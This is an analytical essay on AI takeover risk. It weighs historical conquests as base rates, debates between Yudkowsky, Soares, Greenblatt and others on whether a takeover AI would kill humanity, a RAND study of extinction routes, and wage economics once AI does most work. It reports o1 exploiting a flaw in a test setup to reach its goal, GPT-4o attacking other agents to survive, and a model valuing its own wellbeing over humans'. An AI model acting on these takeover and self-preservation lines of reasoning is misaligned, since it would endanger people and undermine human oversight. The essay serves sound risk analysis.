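Relying on famous disasters makes the base rate look too high. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with precedents that "already caused serious harm". Cases that ended well don't qualify, so the list would look much the same whether 5 per cent or 95 per cent of such encounters ended in disaster. A reader objected that cancer and parasites haven't stopped life from flourishing and that most governments are not controlled by their own national guard. Miller agreed that the essay would have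 been stronger if it had included successful defences.

Miller's section on unequal power covers the Aztecs, the Incas, the English after 1066, the Chinese under the Manchus, and peoples in India, Africa and Australia. All of them lost power to outsiders, and all have many living descendants. Although Miller chose these cases to show harm, the only extinctions the section mentions are of island species. However, the list concentrates on large societies and leaves out those most likely to vanish. Daniel Kokotajlo was more cautious when he wrote about the conquistadors for AI Impacts, warning that one set of case studies proves nothing about AI.

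Colonial cases are also not independent. British officials, settlers, diseases, weapons and legal doctrines moved between Newfoundland, Australia and New Zealand, so the bad outcomes in all three may have had largely the same cause. Counting them as three separate tests overstates the evidence.

The base rate also depends on the unit counted. According to Freitas-Groff's sources, 67 per cent of megafauna genera and 50 per cent of megafauna species disappeared after humans spread, or 34 per cent of species if medium-sized mammals are included. Human cases vary even more. Counted as one people, Native Americans survived, but a considerable number of individual tribes died out. For individuals alive at the time, the relevant figure is closer to the population decline of nine in ten, which is presumably what someone living through a transition would care about most.

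Finally, humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would have been left to record its extinction. If inventions had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on one planet and a 90 per cent chance on another, any surviving historians on either planet would report that no invention had ever wiped them out. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural disasters and thinks it matters less for recent dangers such as nuclear war. It doesn't distort counts of mammoths or Beothuk, because people remained to notice that they had gone.

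### Ten peoples on the five measures

The table covers ten peoples from earlier sections. The second column gives each people's largest known fall in population, whatever caused it, and the other columns describe their position today.

| People | Population lost | Descendants alive | Recognisable group | Institutions and language | Share in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beothuk | Nearly all | Disputed | No | Lost | None |
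| Taíno of Hispaniola | Over 99% | Yes | Disputed | Lost | Only as individual citizens |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Over 90% | Yes | Yes | Language reconstructed | Small minority |
| Moriori | 94% | Yes | Yes | Mostly lost, some revival | Small minority |
| Aboriginal people of mainland Australia | At least two thirds | Yes | Yes | Some languages and land rights | Small minority |
| Māori | About half | Yes | Yes | Language and tribal bodies | Minority with treaty claims |
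| Cherokee | Perhaps a quarter, during the expulsion | Yes | Yes | Language and own government | Own government, small minority nationally |
| Nahuas of central Mexico | Roughly 90% | Yes | Yes | Language | Minority |
| Romans of Gaul | Unknown | Yes | No, merged with the Franks | Language and church | Full, within the merged population |
| Chinese under the Manchus | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Language, and the old state until 1912 | Full since 1912 |

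All ten peoples lost control of their land or government. Two or three ceased to exist as separate peoples, and at most one left no descendants. Only the Chinese and the Romans of Gaul ended up with a full share in the state that governs them, and both had greatly outnumbered their conquerors. The three peoples who began with fewer than 10,000 members all lost more than 90 per cent of them. The Nahuas were far more numerous but lost about as large a share, so a large population did more to help a people survive as a group than to prevent deaths among its members.

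These ten cases are very weak statistical evidence. One extinction in ten suggests a rate of 10 per cent, but even for a random and independent sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.3 to 45 per cent. If the Beothuk do have descendants, it would run from 0 to 31 per cent. The sample is neither random nor independent. Four of the peoples are in it because someone declared them extinct, and five lost their land to the British or to settlers from former British colonies. Counting only one case per conquering power would leave five cases, and even if all five peoples had survived, that would still be compatible with an extinction rate of 50 per cent.

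It is also unclear which rows humanity most resembles. Eight billion people are closer in number to the Chinese than to the Moriori, but they have even fewer places to flee to than the Moriori did. The descendants column is probably too hopeful a guide for AI, because Taíno ancestry survived through children whom islanders had with the newcomers, and people cannot have children with an AI.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

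Yudkowsky thinks none of this counting applies to AI. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky 2005) argues that reference-class forecasting needs past cases that are nearly independent and come from the same distribution. He considers anything looser an analogy, and says people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. His 2010 essay compares good reference-class forecasting to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar ones. He argues that self-improving AI would be the first ball from a new barrel, unlike student essays, which all come from one.

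Yudkowsky argues that the result is "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps insisting on its favourite class. One of his opponents put AI among beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that such beliefs had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth, and predicted an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design as comparisons, but he would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

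Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as predicted causes of the end of civilisation, and adds AI. Such a list is flawed as evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction to it.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's essay that the issue was how well grounded each side's concepts were, and that he had never tried to end the argument by citing a base rate. He wanted to know what Yudkowsky's terms "intelligence" and "self-improving" left out, and how well other people's forecasts had done when they used them. Yudkowsky's preferred method also relies on analogies, according to Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who complain that his recent book with Nate Soares supports its vague theory with long parables and analogies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the dispute, because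 critics say their work will destroy the world.

Freitas-Groff agrees that a base rate should only start the discussion, but he argues that comparing many reference classes at least shows what someone must believe to reach a given estimate. Of the classes he compared, only the loss of megafauna to humans yields an extinction risk in the middle or high double digits. Comparing cases can also test a theory. For example, if intelligence in general leads its possessors to seize resources, intelligent animals should do so too. His own final probabilities were higher than his base rates.

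Yudkowsky's barrel argument is a good reason not to use any percentage from the ten peoples as a forecast for AI. But a single counterexample can refute a claim about what always happens, even if the cases are not a random sample. The Nahuas survived, so a much stronger party does not always exterminate the weaker one. The Aboriginal Tasmanians also survived, despite being officially declared extinct, but they remain a small minority on their island, so a people who survive do not always regain control.

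## Whether AI systems that seized power would leave humans alive

Past conquests can't settle what an AI takeover would do to people, so writers mostly reason from what the AI systems would want and what they could physically do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect everyone to die. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction. Both sides agree that humans would lose control of their future, so they disagree almost entirely about whether people would survive.

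All the percentages in this debate are personal guesses. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and people who give a probability of "doom" sometimes mean extinction and sometimes something less severe. The guesses are still useful because they rest on separate claims about causes, some of which are easier to judge than the overall probability.

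### The case for extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and every other sentient creature. It could use the energy and materials that people live on, without wishing to harm anyone. For example, it could burn plants and animals for fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. This one-time gain is a weak motive, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to forgo it.

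The sun is a much larger source of energy, and an AI that wanted a great deal of it might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the sun that captures nearly all its light. Earth would then freeze. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to the essay, thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are a more important danger, because they would ruin the climate.

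Soares also argues that even an AI with plenty of energy might kill humans, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, perhaps one strong enough to threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people closely enough to stop every attempt. A commenter disputed this, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies.

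Being useful to an AI would protect people only until it could make something more useful out of the same matter. Cows survive partly because humans can't yet turn the matter in them into something more useful, while most of today's horses survive because people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too. But Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

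The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion. According to a critical review in Mindplex, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, they believe that any lab or nation that builds an ASI dooms everyone, because the ASI could spread uncontrollably. They do not object to machine minds as such, and in a footnote they hope that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, will eventually fill the stars.

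Industrial growth could also kill people without a coup. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. Like the settlers who cut the Beothuk off from the coast of Newfoundland, the robots take the food supply even if they don't intend to kill anyone.

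### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of living people on average and would cause human extinction about 25 per cent of the time. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. He finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
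|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AI systems that actively want to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of takeovers, he expects an average of 35 per cent of people to die. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51 per cent of people, just over four billion.

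He doesn't show how he reached 35 per cent, but his other figures give nearly the same number. They imply that, in futures where humanity survives, expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average and the takeover about 21 per cent. Deliberate killing might add 3 per cent. Multiplying the survival rates (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97) leaves 64 per cent alive, so 36 per cent die.

These results depend on his definitions. He counts it as death if people are altered without their consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying. Extinction means the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years, so a few thousand people living in shelters on a ruined planet would count as survival.

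In an earlier reply to Soares's essay, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and the chance that it would kill everyone at about 33 per cent. He later cut the first estimate to perhaps 20 per cent. If one careful person can revise a guess by about 30 points, a ten-point difference between two people means very little.

#### Industrial expansion

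Greenblatt accepts that AI systems with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of growth. Their industry might boil the oceans or consume the biosphere for materials. His first point of disagreement with Soares is that preventing this would require very little of the AI systems.

For an AI, the main drawback of keeping humans alive would be delay. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Because a patient AI would be planning to use resources far beyond the solar system, he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything it could eventually obtain.

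A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an AI would lose everything it could reach if it waited ten billion years, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. A one-month delay is one part in 120 billion of that time. Leaving Earth habitable and doing more of the growth in space might mean a delay of up to three years, or about one part in three billion.

So a very weak motive might be enough, and Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems would have one. He first estimates a 20 per cent chance that a weak motive would fail to save people, which makes the chance of survival 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent. But he also sees a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, which would make failure less likely. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly. These adjustments raise the chance of survival to about 75 per cent, leaving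 a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people.

An AI with only a weak motive to spare humans might preserve little besides their lives. It could destroy the biosphere and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks these "uploads" might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. He counts uploading as survival if people consent or would be fine with it on reflection. One reader replied that many people, especially those who hope for an afterlife, would find uploading more frightening than dying.

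#### Motives to kill, and the takeover itself

Humans feature heavily in AI training data, so a misaligned system might develop strong preferences about humans, such as wanting to rewire their brains. Another powerful party might also reward it for harming people as part of a threat. Greenblatt considers both unlikely. He expects that an AI reflecting on its goals would usually settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time.

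He is much less sure how many people the takeover itself would kill, and thinks it could be most of humanity or almost no one. A weaker AI is more dangerous because it might not be confident of winning, or of staying in power, while billions of people could resist. Failed attempts could also cause many deaths. Having many rogue AI systems in different positions would make it more likely that at least one of them stood to gain from starting a pandemic.

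A larger gap in capability may not always be worse for the weaker party. A far superior AI could do whatever it liked with humanity once in power, but it would have less need to kill people to get there. Killing might even set it back by alarming people who could still respond, or by costing it human allies.

Other readers expected a takeover to kill more people. One thought that provoking a nuclear war might be the easiest route to power for an AI with enough robots to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity, and that human coups usually kill a small share of the population. Another reader objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that rulers living off mineral wealth need very few of their citizens. That is a fair answer about coups, but Esteban and colleagues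 found that these are also the conditions in which rulers have most to gain from mass killing after they take power.

### Why a low price might not save anyone

Yudkowsky disputes the idea that humans are safe because sparing them would be cheap. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he works out that a hole in a Dyson sphere large enough to light Earth would cost an AI about 0.000000045 per cent of the sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect the money. (Yudkowsky also denies that humanity could earn its sunlight through trade.)

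Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to the people he was addressing, who think the size of the solar system is enough to protect Earth. It doesn't refute Greenblatt, who agrees that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky himself says the important condition is whether Arnault wants to spend the money. He and Greenblatt disagree about how likely an AI is to want humans alive.

#### Slight concern and slight spending

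A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something may lead to devoting no resources to it. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1 per cent of the time. In the same way, if saving Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, an AI might like having humans around and still prefer to keep the galaxy, with its hundred billion stars.

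Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that billionth is. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The peach example does show that his 85 per cent assumes more concern than it seems to, because an AI that merely prefers a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them wouldn't count as slightly concerned.

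The commenter also pointed out that an AI acting on weak motives might act on the wrong ones. For example, it might kill everybody while acting on a faint wish to make Earth beautiful or economically productive. Soares similarly expects any weak preference about humans to be distorted, so that something other than existing people would satisfy it best. Domestication is a worrying precedent, since people who wanted what the aurochs could provide bred it into cattle, and the aurochs went extinct.

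#### Impatience, rivalry and neglect

Greenblatt lists several ways a real but weak motive could fail. One is impatience. If an AI valued each year 5 per cent less than the one before, a month's wait would reduce what it hoped to gain by about 0.4 per cent, roughly four million times the billionth in his main argument. He adds that very impatient systems would have less reason to attempt a takeover and would be more willing to accept deals from humans.

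AI systems racing each other might be unable to risk any delay. Take a hypothetical case in which two equally strong rivals each double their industry every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect humans, it will be half the size of the other when it starts again. The delay barely sets back AI systems as a whole, but the one that paused could be destroyed by its rival.

Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Rival AI systems might also agree to slow down together, although this wouldn't necessarily help humans. Another commenter on Soares's essay noted that the colonial powers constantly fought one another and still took control from the people they colonised.

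An AI might also never get around to saving people. Human organisations are bad at acting on small priorities that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI that is already managing an enormous industrial expansion.

He also allows that some AI systems may not want to expand quickly. Yudkowsky doubts that they would stay that way, because companies want AI that solves hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, the target that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model used another flaw in the test setup to start a new copy of the target and get the answer from it. A company that accidentally built a less persistent AI would probably replace it with a more persistent one. But persistence at a set task doesn't show that a system wants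 unlimited resources for itself.

#### How much depends on the 85 per cent

Greenblatt bases the 85 per cent on two sources of concern for people. The AI might care about them itself, or others might offer it something in exchange for keeping them alive. Those others could be aliens it expected to meet later, or "acausal" trading partners, who never communicate with the AI but cooperate because each side can predict how the other would behave. He told one reader that kindness alone had roughly a 50 per cent chance, and that he considered trade more important. Another reader put the chance of even a little concern, from any source, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

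The table applies these three views to Greenblatt's first calculation, before he adjusts it for strong concern and slow expansion.

| Chance that the AI has slight concern | Expansion kills most people if concern is enough 80% of the time | Expansion kills most people if concern is enough 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (kindness or trade) | 32% | 66% |
| 50% (kindness alone) | 60% | 80% |
| 15% (the sceptical reader) | 88% | 94% |

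Most of the gap between Greenblatt and the pessimists therefore comes from one guess about motives. Nobody can check whether distant aliens would trade for human lives, so the middle row is probably the safer guide. Soares is sceptical that they would, and adds that most versions of the plan involve storing and selling copies of people, which most of us would call death.

### How existing models value human lives

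Experiments on existing language models offer weak evidence about AI motives. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices to infer their "exchange rates" between different goods, including lives in different countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of many people, including the average middle-class American.

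These preferences are disturbing, but they don't show indifference. An exchange rate makes sense only if the model assigns some value to the lives in question, and Greenblatt's argument requires very little. The shape of the curves may be more worrying. The researchers fitted logarithmic curves, on which each doubling of a quantity adds the same amount of value. If such a curve held for the whole of humanity, keeping 800,000 people alive would preserve about 60 per cent of the value of keeping all eight billion alive. An AI with those preferences might therefore save a small group and let everyone else die. But nobody knows whether the curves hold at anything like that scale.

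A model's stated choices may also not predict its behaviour. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports a simulation in which two AI agents were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Three other OpenAI models never attacked under either prompt, and Anthropic's Claude models put sharing ahead of self-preservation. GPT-4o's percentages match five attacks in six trials and one in six, so the samples may have been tiny.

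The potential victims in that experiment were other AI agents, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. The experiment is mainly useful as a warning against treating one prompt as a measure of an AI's values. The systems in both studies had no real power to decide whether humans lived.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Christiano and Greenblatt both give a figure of 50 per cent, but they are estimating different things. Christiano thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, whereas Greenblatt's figure is the average share of people who die. Christiano's estimate would be consistent with a 50 per cent chance that two billion people die and a 50 per cent chance that nobody does, which is an average of about 12 per cent.

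His reasoning is otherwise close to Greenblatt's. He estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he says human societies spend much more than that on many causes, including the wishes of gods they are fairly sure don't exist. His biggest worry is conflict between AI systems, followed by weak systems that kill to win or to carry out threats, and systems with unusual goals, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks it less likely that an AI would be completely indifferent to humans and kill them incidentally.

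In a reply to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin doubts that the death toll would be anywhere close to half of humanity. He expects people to fight desperately once the oceans begin to boil, which would force the AI either to lose or to exterminate them. He also argues that societies tend to withstand damage until their defences fail, and then suffer catastrophic losses. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army protects civilians from massacre until it is beaten. He compares this pattern to air accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

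Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent die. These figures include futures without a takeover. If AI systems do take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die on average, which looks far worse than Greenblatt's estimate.

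But the 89 per cent figure seems to rest on the assumption that every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of humanity. If his middle group of outcomes averages 50 per cent dead, his expected deaths come to 33 per cent of humanity. Dividing that by the 37 per cent chance that more than 1 per cent die gives 89 per cent. If 20 points of the remaining 63 per cent were takeovers that killed hardly anybody, expected deaths after a takeover would fall to 58 per cent, close to Greenblatt's figure.

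Human history gives Levin little support, since most of the ten peoples compared earlier lost a large share of their members without dying out. But many of those deaths came from disease, which the conquerors could neither direct nor make kill everyone. His argument fits an enemy that has both the power to kill everyone and a reason to do so. The algebra of mass killing also tended towards all-or-nothing outcomes, for a different reason. An AI with a weak motive to save people could still leave only some of them alive if it built too few shelters or built them too late.

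### Whether an AI could physically kill everyone

In a 2025 study, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed, regardless of its motive. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they looked at nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

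Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. There are just over 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires they started would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would survive even the worst nuclear winter the team considered.

Disease is a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the survivors might struggle to find each other. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and nine in ten villages of 1,000 people would have none. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to deal with communities that had cut themselves off.

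Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas ordinary global warming would leave places to live, if only near the poles. An AI would have to produce the gases without monitors noticing or stopping it.

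Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the necessary physical systems, could win human help while hiding its plans, and could keep operating without people. They thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident, though someone might unintentionally build an AI that met all four conditions. *Extinction of the human species* similarly notes that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans, in every kind of environment they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

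The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the RAND study looked at the wrong stage, because conquerors rarely gain control by killing everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. An AI that took control this way could exterminate people later, by any method and over any length of time. The example is grimmer than the group presents it, because the occupiers and their collaborators went on to murder about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands.

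This reply is right about the order of events, which makes Vermeer's list less reassuring. His conditions are hard to meet for an AI that attacks while humans still run the world. After a complete takeover, the AI would already control the physical systems and would have no need to hide. If it could also maintain itself, only the first condition would remain, and human survival would again depend on what the AI wanted. The study is more reassuring about a failed or partial takeover, in which isolated people could survive and the AI might not.

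### The historical routes to survival

Conquered peoples often survived because their rulers needed workers. Humans would have the same protection at first, since AI systems depend on power stations, mines and chip factories that people run. An AI would probably also need human helpers during the takeover, much as Cortés needed his Tlaxcalan allies. But it could keep its hardware running with just a few million technicians, and it would need them only until robots could do the work.

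Intermarriage, which gave the Taíno living descendants, is impossible with an AI, and the nearest equivalent would be uploading. An upload would preserve a particular person's memories and character, which ancestry does not, but that person would depend entirely on whoever ran the computer. Greenblatt agrees that an upload that nobody ever switches on again is dead.

Refuges like the Mapuche's lasted only until the stronger party was willing and able to follow. A remote valley might protect people from a pandemic or from the fighting in a takeover, and isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction in Vermeer's disease scenario. A valley would not protect them if the AI changed the whole atmosphere or blocked the sun. Refugees would also have to stay hidden for as long as the AI remained hostile, and its industry might reach them even if the AI never looked for them.

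Conquerors short of soldiers and officials, such as the Spaniards in Mexico, had limited control over the people they conquered. An AI that could copy itself would soon have enough of both. This greater control might make it less likely to exterminate people. In Soares's scenario, the AI kills humans partly because it can't be sure of stopping them from building a rival, and that motive disappears if it can watch everyone all the time. The people it spared would have less freedom than almost any colonised population in history, though.

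Some weaker parties survived because the stronger one chose to leave them room. The governor of Fiji kept settlers off native land, and European voters tolerate wolves. The slight concern for humans that Greenblatt describes would be protection of this kind, and it is the only one of these routes to survival that would still work if an AI needed no human labour and could reach everywhere. But humans would have no one to appeal to if the AI held effectively all power, whereas Fijians could petition the governor's superiors in London.

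## Whether humans could live from trade and property in an AI economy

Humans could also lose control of their future without any AI scheming to seize power, if firms and governments gradually replaced them with cheaper machines. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* warns that this could even lead to extinction. Whether people survived would depend on what they could still sell or own, and on who would enforce their claims.

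### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

Economists' usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than others would, even if it is worse at making everything. Here is an invented example with one AI and one human.

| | Research in an hour | Meals in an hour | Research given up for each meal |
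|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 units | 50 | 2 units |
| Human | 1 unit | 5 | 0.2 units |

The AI is ten times better at cooking, but it still gains if the human cooks. At a price of 1 unit of research per meal, the human earns 5 units an hour instead of producing 1. The AI pays 5 units for meals that would have cost it 10 units of lost research. (An AI doesn't eat, of course. The meals stand for any routine work it needs, such as repairing servers.)

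In the same example, the human can earn at most 10 units an hour, because the AI won't pay more than 2 units for a meal. Now suppose the land and energy that keep a person alive for an hour could instead run the AI for an hour and yield 100 units of research. The human would have to outbid someone willing to pay 100 units for them, so an hour's wage would cover at most six minutes of survival. The human would starve, even though trade still makes both sides better off than no trade.

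Making the AI better at research doesn't help the human cook. If it produced 1,000 units of research an hour, the most it would pay for an hour's cooking would rise to 100, but the resources that keep the cook alive would be worth 1,000. However productive the AI becomes, he can earn up to a tenth of what an hour of its time is worth, because he cooks a tenth as fast. He can live on that only if keeping him alive takes less than a tenth of the resources the AI needs.

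Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept this limit but think it may not apply for a long time. They imagine an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers and is short of computer chips. People don't need chips to live, so the AI can feed them without giving up much of what it needs, and it may pay them well to maintain its hardware. If the AI is short of energy instead, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it does better to take the power stations and let the people die.

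An AI economy would presumably keep making more chips until it ran short of something that can't be manufactured, such as land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Covered in solar panels, that much land might generate 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool perhaps ten of today's most powerful AI chips. Solar panels could fill deserts first, so competition for farmland may be a long way off.

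Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the argument with a standard model of production:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

- Y is total output, and A is the level of technology.
- L is labour, including AI systems that can do any human job.
- K is capital, such as factories and roads.
- W is land, or anything else that investment cannot increase.
- *a*, *b* and *c* measure how much output depends on each of these, and they add up to 1.

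In a competitive market, the wage equals the output one more worker adds, which is *a* × Y / L. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for *a*, *b* and *c*, wages change as follows.

| Change in the economy | New wage, as a share of the old |
|---|---|
| Ten times the labour, same capital | 40% |
| Ten times the labour and capital | 79% |
| A thousand times the labour and capital | 50% |
| A thousand times the labour and capital, and technology twice as good | 100% |

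The first row could describe a sudden boom in AI systems before anyone has built the factories for them to work in. The last row is the basis for the piece's fairly hopeful view of the early years. Technological progress has outpaced population growth since the Industrial Revolution, and AI should speed that progress up. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by a number with about 130 digits. Once progress slows, adding more AI systems to the same land lowers pay.

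Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. AI removes that floor, since machines would keep working at wages too low to keep people alive. By one guess, human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds concern only wages and don't cover whether people could live on other income.

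### What happened to horses

Horses are the standard example of a workforce that machines made redundant. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87 per cent. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million over roughly the same period (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

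Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor but had little reason to breed new ones. Slaughter accounted for only part of the decline in numbers. In 1940 the animals killed in federally inspected plants equalled 6 per cent of that year's decline. The figure reached 49 per cent by 1956, when most of the slaughtered animals became dog and cat food.

For centuries before that, every prediction of the horse's demise had been wrong. *Learning more from horse employment history* says a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road. Yet canals didn't put horses out of work, because cheaper transport meant far more goods to move. Railways did destroy some jobs, and the number of daily coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to the station, and the number of horses working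 in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The tractor was different because it eventually did nearly everything a farm horse did. Early tractors were huge and couldn't weed between growing crops, and a 1915 sales booklet told farmers they would always need some horses for light jobs. The first general-purpose tractor that could work among row crops came out in 1924. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but that work was worth less than it cost to keep them.

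Falling prices didn't save horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. The essay's author suggests in the comments that the other costs of a horse, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way. This weakens the comparison with humans, because AI could make almost everything people buy cheaper, including medical care and housing. A low wage would then go further than a horse's earnings did.

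*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives more reasons to think that humans will do better than horses did. People can use new machines, whereas a horse couldn't learn to drive a tractor. They are also harder to replace, because customers may prefer a human nurse or musician. And humans own the AI systems, so they will have money to spend on one another's services. The few jobs left for horses, such as racing, mostly require a horse, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* lists sport, entertainment and companionship as human equivalents. But it adds that no economic law guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who needs one, or that they will pay enough to live on.

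The biggest difference between humans and horses is that humans can own property and vote. A retired person, for example, can live on savings and a pension without earning a wage.

### Employment so far

The evidence so far supports the optimists. Epoch AI notes that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, without the lasting mass unemployment that many people feared.

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of horses to warn of what machines would do to workers. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, which seemed to support his warning, but according to *Learning more from horse employment history*, it has generally stayed far below that level since, and median real wages have not fallen as he feared.

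This record is not enough to predict what AI will do, because the machines of those years still needed people for most jobs, just as canals and railways needed horses. The number of transport horses in England grew over the fifty years to 1901. Rising employment or a bad decade for graduates would therefore be only weak evidence of whether people are safe or doomed.

### Living from capital or taxes

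If people owned the machines, they could live very well without working. World output is about $14,000 a year per person. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and only 1 per cent of its income went to people, split equally, each would still get about $14,000 a year. That income would buy less if AI systems had bid up the price of farmland, but people who owned farmland would gain.

The poorest half of the world's adults now own about 2 per cent of its wealth, and most of them live in countries with no large AI company to tax. An American tax on AI profits could support every American without helping anyone in Bangladesh.

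Even well-off owners could lose their position over time if they spent a larger share of their income than their competitors did. For example, people might own 90 per cent of all capital, while AI systems own the rest or control it through companies. Suppose every investment returns 20 per cent a year, and people spend half their returns while the AI systems reinvest everything. After fifty years, people would have 117 times as much capital as they started with, but their share would have fallen from 90 per cent to 10. They would be rich, and nobody would have stolen from them, but they would no longer decide much.

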